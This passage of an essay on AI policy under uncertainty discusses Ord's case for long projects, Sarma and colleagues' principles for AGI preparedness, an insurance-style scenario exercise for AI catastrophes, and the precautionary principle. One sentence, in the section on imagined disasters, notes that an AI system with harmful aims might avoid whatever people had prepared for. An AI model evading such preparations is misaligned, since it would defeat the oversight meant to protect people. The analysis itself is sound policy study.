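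Ord also defends projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have, and is still a better choice than any quicker project worth less than that. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best about half the time after they allow for AI. He adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours doing it soon.

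Ord considers the probability used in the calculation about the book very uncertain, but changing it doesn't affect the result much. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 2 in 5 instead of 1 in 5, the book would still keep 60 per cent of its value. His evidence that long projects can be worthwhile is weaker. It includes two successes, his own book on existential risk and a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, but he gives no count of similar projects that failed.

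One person can't easily prepare for both 2028 and 2045, so Ord wants people to hedge as a community, with some preparing for each date. This is reasonable for funders, who can divide their money. A government can divide its budget the same way, but it can't both ban a technology and permit it.

### Strategies that don't need a date

Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AGI forecasting, also want governments to prepare for a range of dates. They offer four principles:

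- Treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal that justifies contingency planning.
- Accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter.
- Give priority to investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.
- Match the timing of each response to its subject.

In the last and most specific principle, Sarma and colleagues say that security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to set up retraining and unemployment insurance in advance because doing so takes years.

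Sarma and colleagues would have governments assume the earlier plausible dates when planning for security, on the grounds that being caught unprepared is far worse than building test facilities too soon. The staged plan in the example follows the same reasoning, since it costs 3 if the technology is late and saves 52 if it is early. The argument works for cheap measures, but they acknowledge that people can also use it to justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They also acknowledge that preparing has drawbacks of its own. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, for example, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued.

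Their advice on warning signs is less clear. They recommend setting explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against letting indicators set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without policy changing much. If a trigger only prompts a reassessment, a government can adapt its response, but it can also do nothing. They also admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time, so even these investments aren't useful on every timeline.

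### Putting a price on imagined disasters

All these methods depend on somebody having thought of the right scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce more scenarios and estimate how much damage each would do. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to price imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries it about ten kilometres. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets an insurer look up which of its customers are in the area and add up the losses.

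For AI, the process would work as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and at which points someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters also update their estimates using disasters that really happen.
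4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of the exercise moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. In their mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from an imagined catastrophe is its frequency times its average damage. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, for example, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who doesn't take part but would have thought of a quarter of such scenarios anyway underestimates the loss by three quarters, or $150 million.

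The underwriters work separately from the writers so that a vivid story doesn't automatically get a high probability. This is a sensible safeguard, but the proposal requires more of underwriters than the Atlanta exercise did. The government mainly asked insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, which they could work out from their own policies. It didn't need them to estimate how likely the bomb was. Underwriters have no record from which to estimate the frequency of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so their figures would be credences like everyone else's. The mathematical model allows for errors in the estimated damage, but its basic version assumes that these errors average zero, which they won't if all the underwriters share a bias.

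The stories may be worth writing even if their probabilities are unreliable, because someone who reads how a disaster could plausibly unfold may notice a cheap way to interrupt it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also learn from the stories, and that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid whatever people had prepared for. They also admit that analysts will fail to imagine some events, and that those who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

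### Precaution in both directions

People cite deep uncertainty both as a reason to restrict a technology and as a reason to leave it alone. Under a well-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This doesn't justify any particular measure, because someone still has to show that the threat is serious and that the measure is worth its cost.

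A person who wants to restrict AI can name extinction as the worst outcome and choose whatever plan avoids it, but an opponent can use the same rule by adding another outcome, such as a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped. The person who favours restriction therefore needs to argue that extinction is more than just possible, that the restriction would make it less likely and wouldn't just move the work to another country, and that the restriction doesn't carry a comparable danger. Each claim needs evidence about AI, and pointing out how little we know doesn't provide it.

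In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not calculate expected costs from extinction forecasts. With billions of lives at stake, even a small probability can justify drastic action. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million, and if the chance is 0.01 per cent, the toll is 800,000. Nobody can tell which probability is more accurate, but either toll is large enough to outweigh almost any other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

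Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. In the example, if *p* is zero, staging costs 3 and waiting costs nothing, so staging passes their test only if it has other benefits worth more than 3, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. If *p* is 50 per cent, staging has an expected cost of 25.5, which is far better than 50 for waiting but worse than 20 for full preparation. A policy can therefore help at every level of risk and still be too weak if the risk is high.

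Someone who wants to leave AI unrestricted also needs further premises. It would be enough to show that problems will appear gradually and that people will be able to correct them, as they usually have with consumer products. Cowen, whose case for going ahead Alexander attacked, assumed that AI would arrive whatever any one country did. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on the principle that those who would limit freedom must justify doing so. Someone who accepts that principle can oppose a ban without claiming that AI is safe, but must also accept that the government may learn of a real danger too late.

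Carpenter and colleagues take no position on how strictly governments should regulate AI, but they warn that imagining the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response. They want planners to also consider how people would probably react to the danger. That is reasonable for a disaster that unfolds over months, but people's reactions offer less protection if the damage is complete before anyone notices.

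Lawmakers can limit the harm from being wrong by making some measures easier to reverse. For example, they might require AI companies to get approval before training their largest systems, under a law that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it. If the evidence is still inconclusive by then, the restriction ends, whereas a ban that lasts until developers prove such training safe would stay in place.
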